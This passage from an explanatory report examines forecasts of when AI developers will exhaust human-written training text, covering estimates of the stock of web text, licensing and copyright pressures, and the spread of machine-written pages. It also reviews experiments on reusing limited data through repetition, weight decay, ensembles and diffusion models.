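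They repeated this with 100 words, ranging from common to rare. The median estimate was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. That is more than three times the 75 billion pages in Common Crawl, a free web archive. They estimated that the indexed pages contain 510 trillion tokens, with an interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. The central estimate works out to about 2,000 tokens per page.

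The method relies on Google's result counts, which are unreliable. For the same search terms, Google's ordinary search page shows about half as many results as the programming interface the researchers used.

Google's index also shows no clear growth over the past decade, although the number of internet users has kept rising. One possible reason is that old pages disappear, since most studies find that between 2% and 16% of links break each year. Google may also drop less useful pages to keep its index at a manageable size. A third possibility is that Google and Common Crawl both miss much of the non-Western web, where most of the new users are. In that case the estimate is too low, but much of the missing text is in languages other than English.

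### From 510 trillion tokens to 300 trillion

A lot of web text is useless for training. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that between 10% and 40% of it is good enough, which leaves 51 to 204 trillion tokens. They then raised the figure because models can train on the same text more than once, counting useful repeats as extra data up to five times the original amount.

The result was about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. This is an estimate of how much training the web could support, counting repeated use of the same text, so the amount of unique text may be only a third as large. For example, if a fifth of the web is usable, it provides about 100 trillion tokens of unique text, and if repetition triples the training that text can support, the total is roughly 300 trillion.

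### When demand would catch up

Villalobos and colleagues projected the demand for text in two ways. One projection continues the historical trend, which they put at 2.4 times a year (Epoch's later estimate was 3.7). The other starts from the compute that developers are likely to have, and assumes that they train on 20 tokens per parameter. Since compute is C = 6ND and the model size N is D/20, the amount of text is

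D = √(20C/6)

For a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations, about 1,400 times as many as Llama 3.1 took, this calculation gives around 400 trillion tokens. In the compute-based projection, growth slows after about 2030 because chips, electricity and money limit how fast compute can grow.

The final forecast weights the two projections equally. Its median date for full use is 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

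The date when the text runs out depends surprisingly little on the size of the stock. If demand grows by a factor g each year, a stock k times as large lasts ln k / ln g years longer. With demand growing 2.4 times a year, doubling the stock adds less than ten months, and going from the bottom of the range (100 trillion tokens) to the top (1,000 trillion) adds 2.6 years. Villalobos told Nature in 2024 that a tenfold increase adds "around three years of scaling".

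The growth rate matters much more. A dataset that starts at 20 trillion tokens and grows 3.7 times a year reaches 300 trillion in about two years (20 × 3.7² is 274). At 2.4 times a year it takes about three years, and at 1.5 times a year it takes nearly seven.

Overtraining brings the date forward, because a smaller model trained with the same compute gets through more text. Using five times as many tokens per parameter means training on √5, or about 2.2, times as much text. This table shows what it would take to use 300 trillion tokens, along with the years that Villalobos and colleagues forecast:

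| Tokens per parameter | Model size | Training compute | Forecast year of full use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 2028 |
| 100 | 3 trillion | 5.4 × 10²⁷ | 2027 |
| 2,000 | 150 billion | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 2025 |

To estimate how much developers might overtrain, the researchers modelled a company that divides its compute between training a model and running it for customers, who buy more when the model is better or cheaper. If customers care little about price, the company profits most from training on close to 20 tokens per parameter. If they care more, overtraining by a factor of 5 is more profitable, and under stronger assumptions the most profitable factor is about 100.

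The forecast in the last row of the table has already proved wrong. No developer has reported a training run on close to 300 trillion tokens, although the run in that row would have taken only 7.5 times the compute of Llama 3.1. Developers do overtrain small models, such as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, to about the same degree, but large models are too expensive to train that way.

### The 2022 forecast

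*Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026, with a median date of mid-2024. It predicted that lower-quality text would run out between 2030 and 2050.

To estimate the amount of high-quality text, they looked at the contents of three well-known training datasets. About half was text from the web, and the rest was mostly books, scientific papers, code and news. They estimated how much text exists in digitised books, papers and public code, and assumed that these make up 30% to 50% of any good dataset. This gave a total of 9 trillion words, or about 11 trillion tokens. The largest dataset at the time had 2 trillion words.

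The forecast of demand held up well. In April 2024 Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than the estimated total of all high-quality text. But Meta hadn't run out of text, because that estimate was far too low.

Two findings from 2023 changed that estimate. Penedo and colleagues found that carefully filtered web pages alone could train better models than collections of books and papers. A good dataset didn't need to be half books and papers, so the estimated stock of high-quality text rose about fivefold. Muennighoff and colleagues found that models can train on the same text several times with little loss in performance, which raised the effective stock by another factor of 2 to 5. Together, these changes turn 10 trillion tokens into 100 to 250 trillion, not far from the new estimate. If data use grows 2.4 times a year, a stock 30 times larger should last 3.9 years longer, which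 almost exactly matches the shift in the projected date for running out, from 2024 to 2028.

The 2022 paper's main prediction was wrong, although the paper had listed better ways of extracting good text from poor sources among the things that could change its forecast. In less than two years, new research multiplied the estimated supply by 30. Another discovery of this kind could move the 2028 date later. The date could also move earlier if filtering or repetition turns out to work less well for larger models.

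### Use in late 2026

If the largest datasets had kept growing 3.7-fold a year from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens in April 2025, they would have reached 300 trillion around the end of 2026. At 2.4-fold a year, they would have reached about 150 trillion by then.

The published dataset sizes are nowhere near either number. One of the largest datasets, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has more than 32 trillion tokens. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion tokens for a model with a trillion parameters, and the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports about 8.2 trillion.

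Even these numbers overstate how much of the stock of human text developers are using. The datasets in *K2-Horizon* take up about 21.6 terabytes, but only 5.3 terabytes are web and question-answering text. The rest is mathematics, code, reasoning and similar material, some of it rewritten by a model. The A.X K2 developers also used stronger open models to generate training text.

It is hard to be more precise because outsiders usually know how many tokens a model was trained on, but not how many of those tokens people wrote. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 open model releases and found that 37 disclosed the size of their data well enough to meet a standard transparency test. Only three met the test for the mix of subjects and sources, and only two for the mix of languages. Meta's first Llama report listed its data sources and their proportions,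 but Meta's later Llama reports didn't give an equivalent breakdown.

Outsiders often don't know even the total number of tokens used to train a closed model. Villalobos and colleagues guessed about 13 trillion for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra by applying the formula above to estimates of the models' compute. That guess could easily be wrong, since an overtrained model would have used more.

No model with published figures seems to have come close to using the full stock of text by the end of 2026. The largest datasets would now have to triple in size every year to reach 300 trillion tokens by the end of 2028. The median forecast therefore looks too early, unless growth speeds up again or closed models are using much more text than open ones.

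The pause does not prove that text is plentiful, though. Developers may have stopped at about 30 trillion tokens because they preferred to use compute for other things, or because the next 30 trillion would have been much worse. DeepSeek's report emphasizes finding scientific papers, technical reports and other long documents, so DeepSeek was looking for better text as well as more of it.

### Text that developers can't freely use

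Text that is cheap, good and lawful to use could run out before text as a whole does. In *AI三大投入中，普通企业只有一张牌*, an essay on a Chinese business news site, 刘 and 段 (2026) argue that the "data wall" is a limit on the usable supply of data, not the total amount. They say the part getting scarcer is the data that is both publicly available and legal to use.

Many website owners now tell AI companies not to collect their pages with automated programs called crawlers. According to Nature, the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group that audits AI datasets, measured these restrictions in three widely used collections of web text. Among the best and most used sources, the share of tokens under such restrictions rose from less than 3% in 2023 to between 20% and 33% in 2024.

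If demand grew by a factor of 2.4 each year, losing a third of the whole stock would bring the date of full use forward by only about six months. But these restrictions apply to some of the most valuable text, such as news, so they could do more damage than losing the same amount of average text. They also don't remove copies that companies have already made, so newcomers and academics may suffer more than the companies that collected the web early. Shayne Longpre, who leads the Data Provenance Initiative, told Nature that academics would be hit hardest if developers have to pay for access.

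Some owners now license text they used to give away. 刘 and 段 report that Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its users' posts, and that OpenAI's five-year deal with News Corp is worth more than $250 million.

The Reddit deal gives a very rough idea of what it might cost to license the web. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Reddit holds about 600 billion tokens, so Google pays around $100 a year per million tokens. At the same price, 100 trillion tokens would cost $10 billion a year. Most web text is surely worth less to developers than Reddit's, and Google's payment also covers new posts. Even the richest companies would find it painful to pay $10 billion a year, and most others couldn't afford it, but the text would not have run out.

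Paying people to write new text would cost far more. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

**Copyright.** American courts have not settled whether developers need permission to train on copyrighted text. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) reviews the main cases. In June 2025, two judges in California ruled that AI companies' use of books was fair use, which requires no permission, although one of them added that such copying will often be illegal. In September 2026, an appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used Westlaw's summaries of court cases to train a competing legal search tool. The court distinguished this tool from generative AI, so its decision doesn't settle the question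 for chatbots. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, and the combined cases by authors and news publishers were still open in November 2026.

Anthropic separately agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026. A company can evidently have to pay a lot over how it obtained its copies, whatever the courts decide about training on them.

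Buying the books avoids that problem. 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a July 2026 article from a Chinese technology site, reports that AI companies have been buying used books in orders of between 1,000 and a million copies. Booksellers' sales rose fivefold within months. Books in one collection that Villalobos and colleagues examined averaged about 140,000 tokens. At that length, a million different books would contain about 140 billion tokens, or less than half a percent of DeepSeek-V4's training data. Since the books add so little text, companies must be buying them for their quality.

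Some of the text that developers want most has never been written. In *大模型竞争进入下半场*, an article in a Chinese science newspaper, 姚 (2026) complains that most web text is about everyday life and entertainment, with too little on medicine, law or precision manufacturing. 刘 and 段 add that even hospital records mostly contain doctors' conclusions and not their reasoning.

They contrast this with programming, where the developer site GitHub hosts more than 500 million code projects. Many are public, along with their revision histories and discussions. A computer can also check whether the code works. These advantages probably help explain why AI has become so good at programming, and why it may need specially made data in other professions.

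### Private messages, pictures and video

The estimate of 300 trillion tokens leaves out everything that people write in private. Villalobos and colleagues tried to measure this too. They estimated that closed platforms such as Facebook and Instagram hold about as much text as the indexed web. Meta's messaging apps carried 100 billion messages a day in 2020, which they counted as 165 trillion tokens a year. (They took an average message of 5.66 words to be 4.5 tokens. By their own ratio of 0.8 words per token it should be about 7, but the estimate is rough anyway.)

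Adding closed platforms and messaging apps to a high estimate of the web gives about 3,000 trillion tokens before any quality filter. The researchers thought that this extra text would delay full use of the supply by only a year and a half. They also doubted that anyone would be able to use it all, because training on private messages would gravely violate privacy, much of the text is of poor quality, and competing companies control different parts of it. A company can use its own users' data, but policies vary. Nature reports that Meta trains AI on audio and images from its virtual-reality headsets, while Zoom's terms rule out training on customers' content.

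Villalobos and colleagues converted images and video into tokens to compare them with text. One study suggested that an image carries at least as much information as three tokens, while image models often use hundreds of tokens per image, so the researchers chose a middle value of about 30. People take perhaps two trillion photographs a year, so ten years of photographs come to several hundred trillion tokens. The researchers counted each second of video as one image and estimated that all video comes to around a quadrillion tokens, similar to the text on the web.

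On these figures, images and video together would postpone the limit by only a few years. But the rate used to convert them into an equivalent amount of text is little more than a guess, and video could be much more useful for learning how objects move than for learning to write. Video is also far easier to produce than text. If all the camera sensors manufactured in 2020 had recorded for a year, they would have produced hundreds of thousands of times as much video as people upload to YouTube annually.

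### Machine-written pages

A growing amount of text on the web is written by AI. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used a detection program to check 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, collected between January 2021 and July 2026, for AI writing. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the program flagged about 1% of .com pages, which is a rough estimate of how often it mistakes human writing for AI.

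The proportion is much higher for new text. More than a third of pages published after the release of ChatGPT showed signs of AI. That figure is less certain because, according to the Pew Research Center's methodology, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and those pages aren't a random sample. A separate study based on the Internet Archive found a similar share, 35%.

Estimates for articles alone are even higher. The marketing agency Graphite ran three AI-text detectors on more than 55,000 web pages, counting only articles of at least 100 words. According to The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026), the share of articles written by AI reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's launch and 48% after two years, but has stayed around 50% since January 2025.

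Machine-written pages make it harder to add to the stock of human text, though they don't reduce the existing stock, since anyone with an older copy of the web still has it. If a third to a half of new pages come from machines, a count of pages will greatly overstate the amount of new human writing, and developers have to filter more carefully to find it. In early 2026, only about 1% of pages on .edu and .gov sites showed signs of AI, compared with more than 9% on .com sites. Experiments have given mixed results on whether machine-written text harms a model.

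### The shortage of Chinese text

The amount of text also varies widely between languages, which a world total doesn't show. According to the count Stan cites, English makes up 49% of web content, Spanish 6%, Japanese 5% and Chinese 1.3%. If tokens follow the same proportions, the indexed web contains about 250 trillion tokens of English but fewer than 7 trillion of Chinese. After quality filtering, between 0.7 and 2.7 trillion tokens of Chinese would remain, so a training set the size of DeepSeek-V4's could be at most about 8% Chinese without repeating text.

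These shares are uncertain. English accounts for about 45% of the pages in Common Crawl, but an observatory of linguistic diversity puts its share of the web at only 20%. China has plenty of text that isn't on the open web, much of it inside apps such as WeChat and Douyin, whose owners don't share data with outside developers. Stan reports that publishers in China have begun to forbid AI training as well.

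In June 2026, the Chinese government responded with a plan to have more data made and shared. The plan covers datasets for industries such as manufacturing, energy, health care and finance. These would help with specialised knowledge more than with everyday language.

Chinese developers have still built some of the strongest open models, with training sets as large as any that companies have published, because a model can learn mathematics, programming and much else from text in other languages. The shortage should matter most for knowledge that people have recorded mainly in Chinese, such as local law, history and culture. DeepSeek's developers say they collected more multilingual text for V4 partly to help it learn rare knowledge from different cultures. For languages with even less text than Chinese, there may be very little more to collect.

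## Experiments on reusing a fixed body of text

A developer who runs short of new text can train on the old text again, but with ordinary training the benefit fades after about four passes, and eventually the model gets worse. Since 2025, researchers have found ways to reach the same loss with roughly five to ten times less text, using far more computing power. They tested these methods on small models, so nobody knows yet whether the largest models would benefit as much.

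### Overfitting

A model can lower its training loss by learning patterns that also hold in other text, such as grammar and common facts, or by memorising its training sentences. If the training text includes "Mrs Okafor missed the ferry", then after enough passes the model can predict "ferry" just from the name. That lowers the loss on this sentence but worsens predictions about anyone else called Okafor. This is called overfitting, and researchers detect it by measuring loss on held-out text, which the model never trains on.

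Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained small language models repeatedly on the same web text, using datasets of 10 to 100 million tokens. The training loss kept falling, but the held-out loss reached its lowest point after roughly 9 to 14 passes and then rose. Larger models reached that point in fewer passes. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar result, with the lowest held-out loss at around 16 passes.

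### A formula for repeated text

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to about 9 billion parameters and up to 1,500 passes over the same text. They then estimated how much new text would be as useful as a repeated dataset:

D_eff = U(1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*)))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant fitted to the results. The formula comes from assuming that each pass is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. The fitted value of R* was about 15, which makes that fraction about 15/16.

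For four passes, R is 3. Since e^(−3/15) is 0.819, D_eff is U(1 + 15 × 0.181), or about 3.7U. Training four times on a billion tokens is therefore about as good as training once on 3.7 billion. As the number of passes grows, the exponential approaches zero and D_eff approaches 16U, so repetition can't make the text worth more than 16 times its size.

| Passes | Worth in fresh passes | Value of the last pass |
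|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 97% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 85% |
| 8 | 6.6 | 65% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 38% |
| 40 | 14.9 | 8% |
| 100 | 16.0 | 0.1% |

The predicted loss comes from replacing D with D_eff in the Chinchilla law, with a similar correction for models that are too large for their text. In one of the largest tests, a model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of the same model trained for one pass over 178 billion tokens.

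Models can learn much more from a small dataset than they do in a single pass. For 100 million tokens, the one-pass model that makes the best use of compute has about 7 million parameters. Muennighoff and colleagues cut the loss by more than half by increasing both the parameters and the number of passes roughly 20 to 60 times, which took about 7,000 times as much compute.

In the formula, extra passes can become worthless but never harmful. Real models do get worse, and the formula badly underestimated the loss of models that made 44 passes. The researchers knew this, and expected that better regularisation could prevent the damage. (Regularisation covers any change to training that discourages memorising.)

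### Weight decay

*Pre-training under infinite compute*, by Kim, Kotha, Liang and Hashimoto at Stanford, tested how much regularisation could improve models trained on 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual settings, increasing model size soon stopped helping. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even when each was trained for the best number of passes over the text for its size.

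The change that helped most in a single model was much stronger weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter stays large only if the training examples keep pushing it away from zero. In each pass, thousands of sentences reinforce a general pattern, but only one reinforces an oddity unique to it, so weight decay removes memorised oddities more easily than general patterns.

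The usual strength is 0.1. In the standard version of the method, each step shrinks a parameter by a fraction equal to the strength times the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. With a learning rate of 0.001, a parameter that nothing else changes loses 0.01% of its value per step and takes about 6,900 steps to halve. Kim and colleagues got the best results for their two largest models with a strength of 3.2, about 30 times the usual, which would halve the same parameter in about 220 steps.

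With strong weight decay, larger models consistently did better. The researchers fitted

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. An infinitely large model would therefore reach a loss of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best model trained with the usual weight decay.

### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of separately trained models whose predictions the developer averages. The models train on the same text but start from different random parameters and process the text in different orders, so they make somewhat different mistakes. Averaging cancels some of these mistakes.

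Yang and colleagues worked out the effect for a simplified, mathematically tractable kind of model. If E models have the same average error, the squared error of their combined prediction is

S + V/E

where S is the error that all the models share and V is the part that differs between them. Four models therefore reduce V to a quarter but leave S unchanged. In their theory, V keeps growing when training goes on too long, while S stays bounded. A larger ensemble can often train for longer before its error starts to rise, and a developer with more compute should increase the number of models at least as fast as the training time of each.

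Ensembles also helped in their experiments with real language models. An ensemble of four models had a loss 0.16 lower than a single model twice as wide, which took about the same compute.

Kim and colleagues found an even clearer advantage for ensembles. Three models with 300 million parameters each did better together than the researchers' estimate for a single model of unlimited size. Ensembles worked best when each member made more passes over the data and had less weight decay than a model used alone would need. Each member then overfits a little, but averaging their outputs removes much of the damage.

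The following table shows how much more text the ordinary method, with its own model size and number of passes tuned, would need to match each approach:

| Method | Estimated limit of the loss | Saving at that limit | Saving with models actually trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay, one model | 3.43 | 2.29 times | 2.09 times (1.4 billion parameters) |
| Weight decay and ensembling | 3.17 | 5.17 times | 3.75 times (five such models) |

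The well-known figure of 5.17 is an estimate for infinitely many models, each infinitely large. The researchers extrapolated it from two fitted curves, one for the number of models and one for their size. The saving of 3.75 times relies on much less extrapolation.

A large ensemble would take a lot of compute to use, because every member has to process every token. The researchers avoided most of this compute through distillation. They used an ensemble of eight models, each with 300 million parameters, to generate new text, then trained a single new model of that size on a mixture of this text and the original 200 million tokens. The ensemble had a loss of 3.32, the new model 3.36, and the best ordinary model of the same size with strong weight decay 3.57. The new model was one-eighth the size of the ensemble and kept 83% of its benefit.

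Distillation worked even with one teacher. A model with 300 million parameters generated text for a new model of the same size, which reached a loss of about 3.43, lower than its teacher's. The new model can't have received information about language that wasn't in the original text or the teacher. One theory is that training from a new random start partly imitates an ensemble of the two models.

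### The Slowrun contest

The NanoGPT Slowrun contest took these ideas further. It fixes the training data at 100 million tokens of web text and puts almost no limit on compute, according to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*. In March 2026, Q Labs reported a tenfold gain in data efficiency in the post *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026). An ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models, with 18 billion parameters in total, trained on the 100 million tokens and matched the performance a standard model would normally need a billion tokens to reach.

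The Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives a model size of about 5 million parameters for 100 million tokens. Each model in the ensemble was 360 times that size. The tenfold gain isn't directly comparable with the fivefold gain at Stanford, because the two projects used different baselines and text.

### Smaller batches and reshuffled documents

Simpler changes to training, such as using smaller batches, can also delay overfitting. A model usually processes a batch of several hundred passages before each adjustment of its parameters. With a smaller batch, each adjustment depends more on which passages the batch happens to contain, and this randomness seems to make memorising harder.

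Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, tested how batch size affects repeated training on a billion tokens. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, reducing the batch from 512 passages to 64 raised the number of useful passes through the data from 8 to 20 and lowered the loss from 3.124 to 2.977. A batch of 16 did worse because the extra parameter updates eventually led to overfitting.

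Training programs usually join documents and cut them into passages of equal length. Regrouping the documents before each pass, so that the model never saw quite the same passages twice, also helped. With this and some changes to how the model stores words, the best number of passes rose to 32 and the loss fell to 2.946. A model with 153 million parameters could make 240 useful passes, up from 40 with the original settings. These results suggest that the limit of 16 in the effective-data formula comes from one way of training rather than from the text itself.

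### Diffusion language models

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. A diffusion language model instead learns to fill in gaps. In training, a program hides a random share of the tokens in a passage, and the model predicts them from the tokens on both sides. The program chooses new gaps on every pass, so the same passage gives the model a different task each time. A passage of L tokens has 2^L possible sets of gaps.

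In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 diffusion models and 100 autoregressive models on 25, 50 or 100 million unique tokens. They fitted the effective-data formula to their diffusion models and got an R* of about 500, compared with 15 for autoregressive models. With an R* of 500, 100 passes over the same text would be worth about as much as one pass over 91 times as much fresh text. On 100 million tokens, the autoregressive models did best after 50 passes, while the diffusion models were still improving at 500.

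*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar advantage with more text. A diffusion model trained on 500 million unique tokens did about as well as an autoregressive model trained on 1.5 billion. The researchers also trained two models with 1.7 billion parameters for about 150 passes over 10 billion tokens of Python code, and the diffusion model overtook the autoregressive one on programming tests.

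When every token is new, diffusion models can need up to 16 times as much compute as autoregressive models to reach the same loss, so they make sense only when text is scarcer than computing power.

Much of the advantage may also come from a weak comparison. Both studies used ordinary weight decay for the autoregressive models, although these need much more when text repeats. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu and colleagues ran the comparison again with 100 million tokens and models of 257 million parameters:

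| Weight decay | Autoregressive loss | Diffusion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Usual (0.1) | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

With strong weight decay, the diffusion model lost its lead. The autoregressive model wasn't necessarily better, because the loss measured for a diffusion model is only an upper bound on its true loss. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) likewise attributes most of the benefit to randomly hiding tokens, and reports that autoregressive models can match or beat diffusion models with suitable regularisation.

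Hiding tokens is still useful in an ordinary model. Xu and colleagues trained autoregressive models on each passage twice, once intact and once with random tokens hidden. At 1.4 billion parameters, this lowered the loss from 3.347 to 3.317, even with strong weight decay. They estimated that the benefit was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text. The technique requires more computing during training but not when the model is used.

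### Larger models or more passes?

A developer with a fixed body of text and more compute can train a larger model, make more passes over the text, or do both. Muennighoff and colleagues recommended doing both, with the number of passes growing slightly faster than the size of the model. Several studies from 2026 replaced their formula and came to different conclusions.

Lovelace and colleagues went back to the Chinchilla law, counted repeated tokens as if they were new, and added a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form, the penalty is

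P × R × N/U

where P is a fitted constant. Each extra pass shrinks the data term a little, by less each time, but adds P × N/U to the loss, and the developer should stop when the cost exceeds the gain. Doubling the size of the model doubles the cost of each pass, so a larger model should stop earlier. In this formula, unlike the older one, too many passes can raise the loss.

They tested the advice by training the model that each formula recommended. These are the results with 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations:

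| Formula | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better. The larger model with fewer passes also did better in two other tests with less text or compute. The new formula fitted the older study's results better than the older formula did. Strong weight decay cut the penalty by about 70%, so the best number of passes depends on both regularisation and model size.

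Xu and colleagues found that cutting the text from 400 million to 100 million tokens raised the loss more for larger models. A formula that adds separate terms for model size and data would predict the same increase for every model, so they rejected that approach. Their formula, SoftQ, lets model size and the amount of text limit each other, and it predicted their results and those of Kim and colleagues better than the alternatives.

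Qin and colleagues kept the idea of effective data but let R* vary. In their experiments, R* fell as models grew and as the amount of unique text per parameter rose. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, their fitted constants give an R* of about 11 for a model with 50 million parameters and 4 for one with 600 million. Extrapolating to 70 billion parameters gives an R* of about 0.6, which means that repeating the text endlessly would add less than one pass over the same amount of new text. They found that rephrased text lost its value faster than repeated text, and predicted that it would be ineffective for models with 7 billion parameters or more. But the largest model they tested had only 600 million parameters, and they used a small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, to rephrase the text.

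The older test at 8.7 billion parameters suggests this decline may be too steep. Under the formula with a varying R*, the test's four passes are worth about 2.7 fresh ones, while a constant R* of 15 makes them worth 3.7. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, a loss 0.5% higher would mean they were worth roughly 3.4. This check is rough because the constants come from different models and text.

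The studies disagree partly because they held different things fixed. Chai and Xiong (2026) found in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* that the damage from repetition depends almost entirely on the number of extra passes times the number of parameters, divided by the number of unique tokens. This is the same quantity as in the simple overfitting penalty. If the text stays the same, a larger model tolerates fewer passes. With a billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When they increased the amount of text in proportion to model size, the best number of passes over ordinary web text stayed near 4 at every size.

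This result also explains why four passes over the same data seemed almost harmless in 2023. The models tested then had about 20 training tokens per parameter counting repeats, or 5 unique tokens per parameter. Three extra passes divided by 5 is 0.6, which is low enough that repetition does very little damage.

In a fit to their own experiments, Chai and Xiong found that as compute grows, a developer with a fixed text should at first increase model size and passes about equally. With 500 million unique tokens, further increases stopped helping at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes. Their models had no weight decay, which lets a developer benefit from much larger increases. So it seems reasonable to increase both model size and passes at first, then add parameters and regularisation rather than more passes.

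Chai and Xiong found that repeated tokens become more valuable when a model has more text per parameter, while Qin and colleagues found that they become less valuable. Chai and Xiong compared runs on repeated text directly with runs on new text. Qin and colleagues worked backwards from a fitted formula, which can turn tiny errors in loss into large errors in the estimated value. The direct comparison seems more trustworthy, but it covers only models with up to 361 million parameters.

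The order of repetition also matters. Chai and Xiong got much worse results when they repeated each portion of the text many times in a row than when they repeated the text as a whole. Code could be repeated fewer times than prose before results suffered, perhaps because code is more predictable.

### Repeating only the scarce text

Developers rarely need to repeat all their text equally. They may have plenty of English web text but little German, mathematical or medical writing, and they can repeat the scarce text without repeating the rest.

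*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 2,000 training runs at Apple, with models of 101 to 805 million parameters. In one set of experiments, the researchers mixed between 50 million and a billion unique tokens of German with an unlimited supply of English. Repeating the German text up to 15 or 20 times gave the best results on German, because the new English text delayed overfitting. They found the same pattern with French, Swahili and mathematics.

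The scarce text should still make up only a small part of the mixture. With 50 million tokens of German, the best share was 9.5% for the smallest model and 1.9% for one with 539 million parameters. At higher shares, training repeated the German text too many times.

Accepting slightly worse text can also be better than repeating the best text. Sedova and colleagues ranked web pages by quality and compared training on the top 1% with training on the top 10%. After 30 billion tokens of training, the broader selection gave a loss of 2.33 and the narrower one 2.80. This suggests that, for a language with little text, loosening the quality filter may help more than another ten passes over the best pages.

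### Could the largest models save as much?

Llama 3.1 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as many as the 200 million used at Stanford. Kim and colleagues repeated their measurements with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves imply that the saving would stay about the same at any scale. Applying this to 15 trillion tokens means extrapolating to more than 9,000 times the largest amount they tested.

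Their models were also very large for the amount of text. The largest had seven parameters for every unique token, while Llama 3.1 had about 37 tokens for every parameter. At seven parameters per token, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would have 105 trillion parameters. Training it for eight passes over the text would take about 7.6 × 10²⁸ operations, or 2,100 times as many as Llama 3.1 took. If training compute grows fourfold a year, reaching that level would take five and a half years, and reaching the level needed for an ensemble of five such models would take more than a year longer.

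Smaller models could make more passes, but training them would take a very long time. Min extrapolated the small-scale results to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion unique tokens. The best training run would make about 214 passes and last 22.6 years on 6,144 processors. It would need only about 25 times the compute of Llama 3.1. However, adding processors wouldn't shorten the run much, because each of its 340 million adjustments can begin only after the previous one is finished. Larger batches would shorten it, but the loss would be higher. Min calls the example illustrative, since it goes far beyond the experiments.

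Even if the savings carry over, they would cover only a few years of growth. With the need for text doubling each year, a 5.17-fold saving would cover about 2.4 years, and a tenfold saving would cover 3.3. The Stanford saving comes on top of ordinary repetition, so four passes and a 5.17-fold saving could together make text go about 19 times as far, enough for 4.3 years. After that, data efficiency would have to keep doubling every year to keep up. These methods also use some of the new compute, which leaves less for everything else.

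Most of these results measure loss, which is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Ni and colleagues found that accuracy on tests could keep improving while held-out loss rose. A model may pick the right answer more often but also become overconfident, giving the true next word a very low probability when it is wrong, which raises the loss sharply. Their diffusion model with a billion parameters, trained for 480 passes over a billion tokens, scored 56% on a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages. On a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, it scored 33%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

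The lower loss led to better scores on simple tests. The best ensemble at Stanford did about 9% better than the best ordinary model on questions about everyday physics and school science. Kim and colleagues also tried their methods on a pretrained Llama model with 3 billion parameters, using 4 billion tokens from a 73-billion-token collection of mathematical text. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 24.3% before this training. It rose to 30.6% with ordinary training, 35.8% with smaller batches and repetition, and 40.6% with an ensemble of eight models. Ordinary training on all 73 billion tokens gave 39.2%.

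The researchers describe this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but the comparison favors their method. The model trained on all 73 billion tokens didn't use the smaller batches, which alone had raised accuracy to 34.5%. It was also a single model, while the ensemble takes eight times as much compute to run. Weight decay, which had helped so much in training from scratch, made no useful difference here.

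## Experiments with machine-made training data

Developers can also use a program to generate new training data, in any quantity their computing budget allows. Models of up to a few billion parameters have learned several times more from a fixed body of text when another model rewrote it. Training on abstract computer-generated patterns looked promising in early 2026, but most of the benefit disappeared when it was compared with a better baseline. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks can take a model beyond what people have written, though mainly in subjects where a program can check whether a result is correct.

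### Can computation create information?

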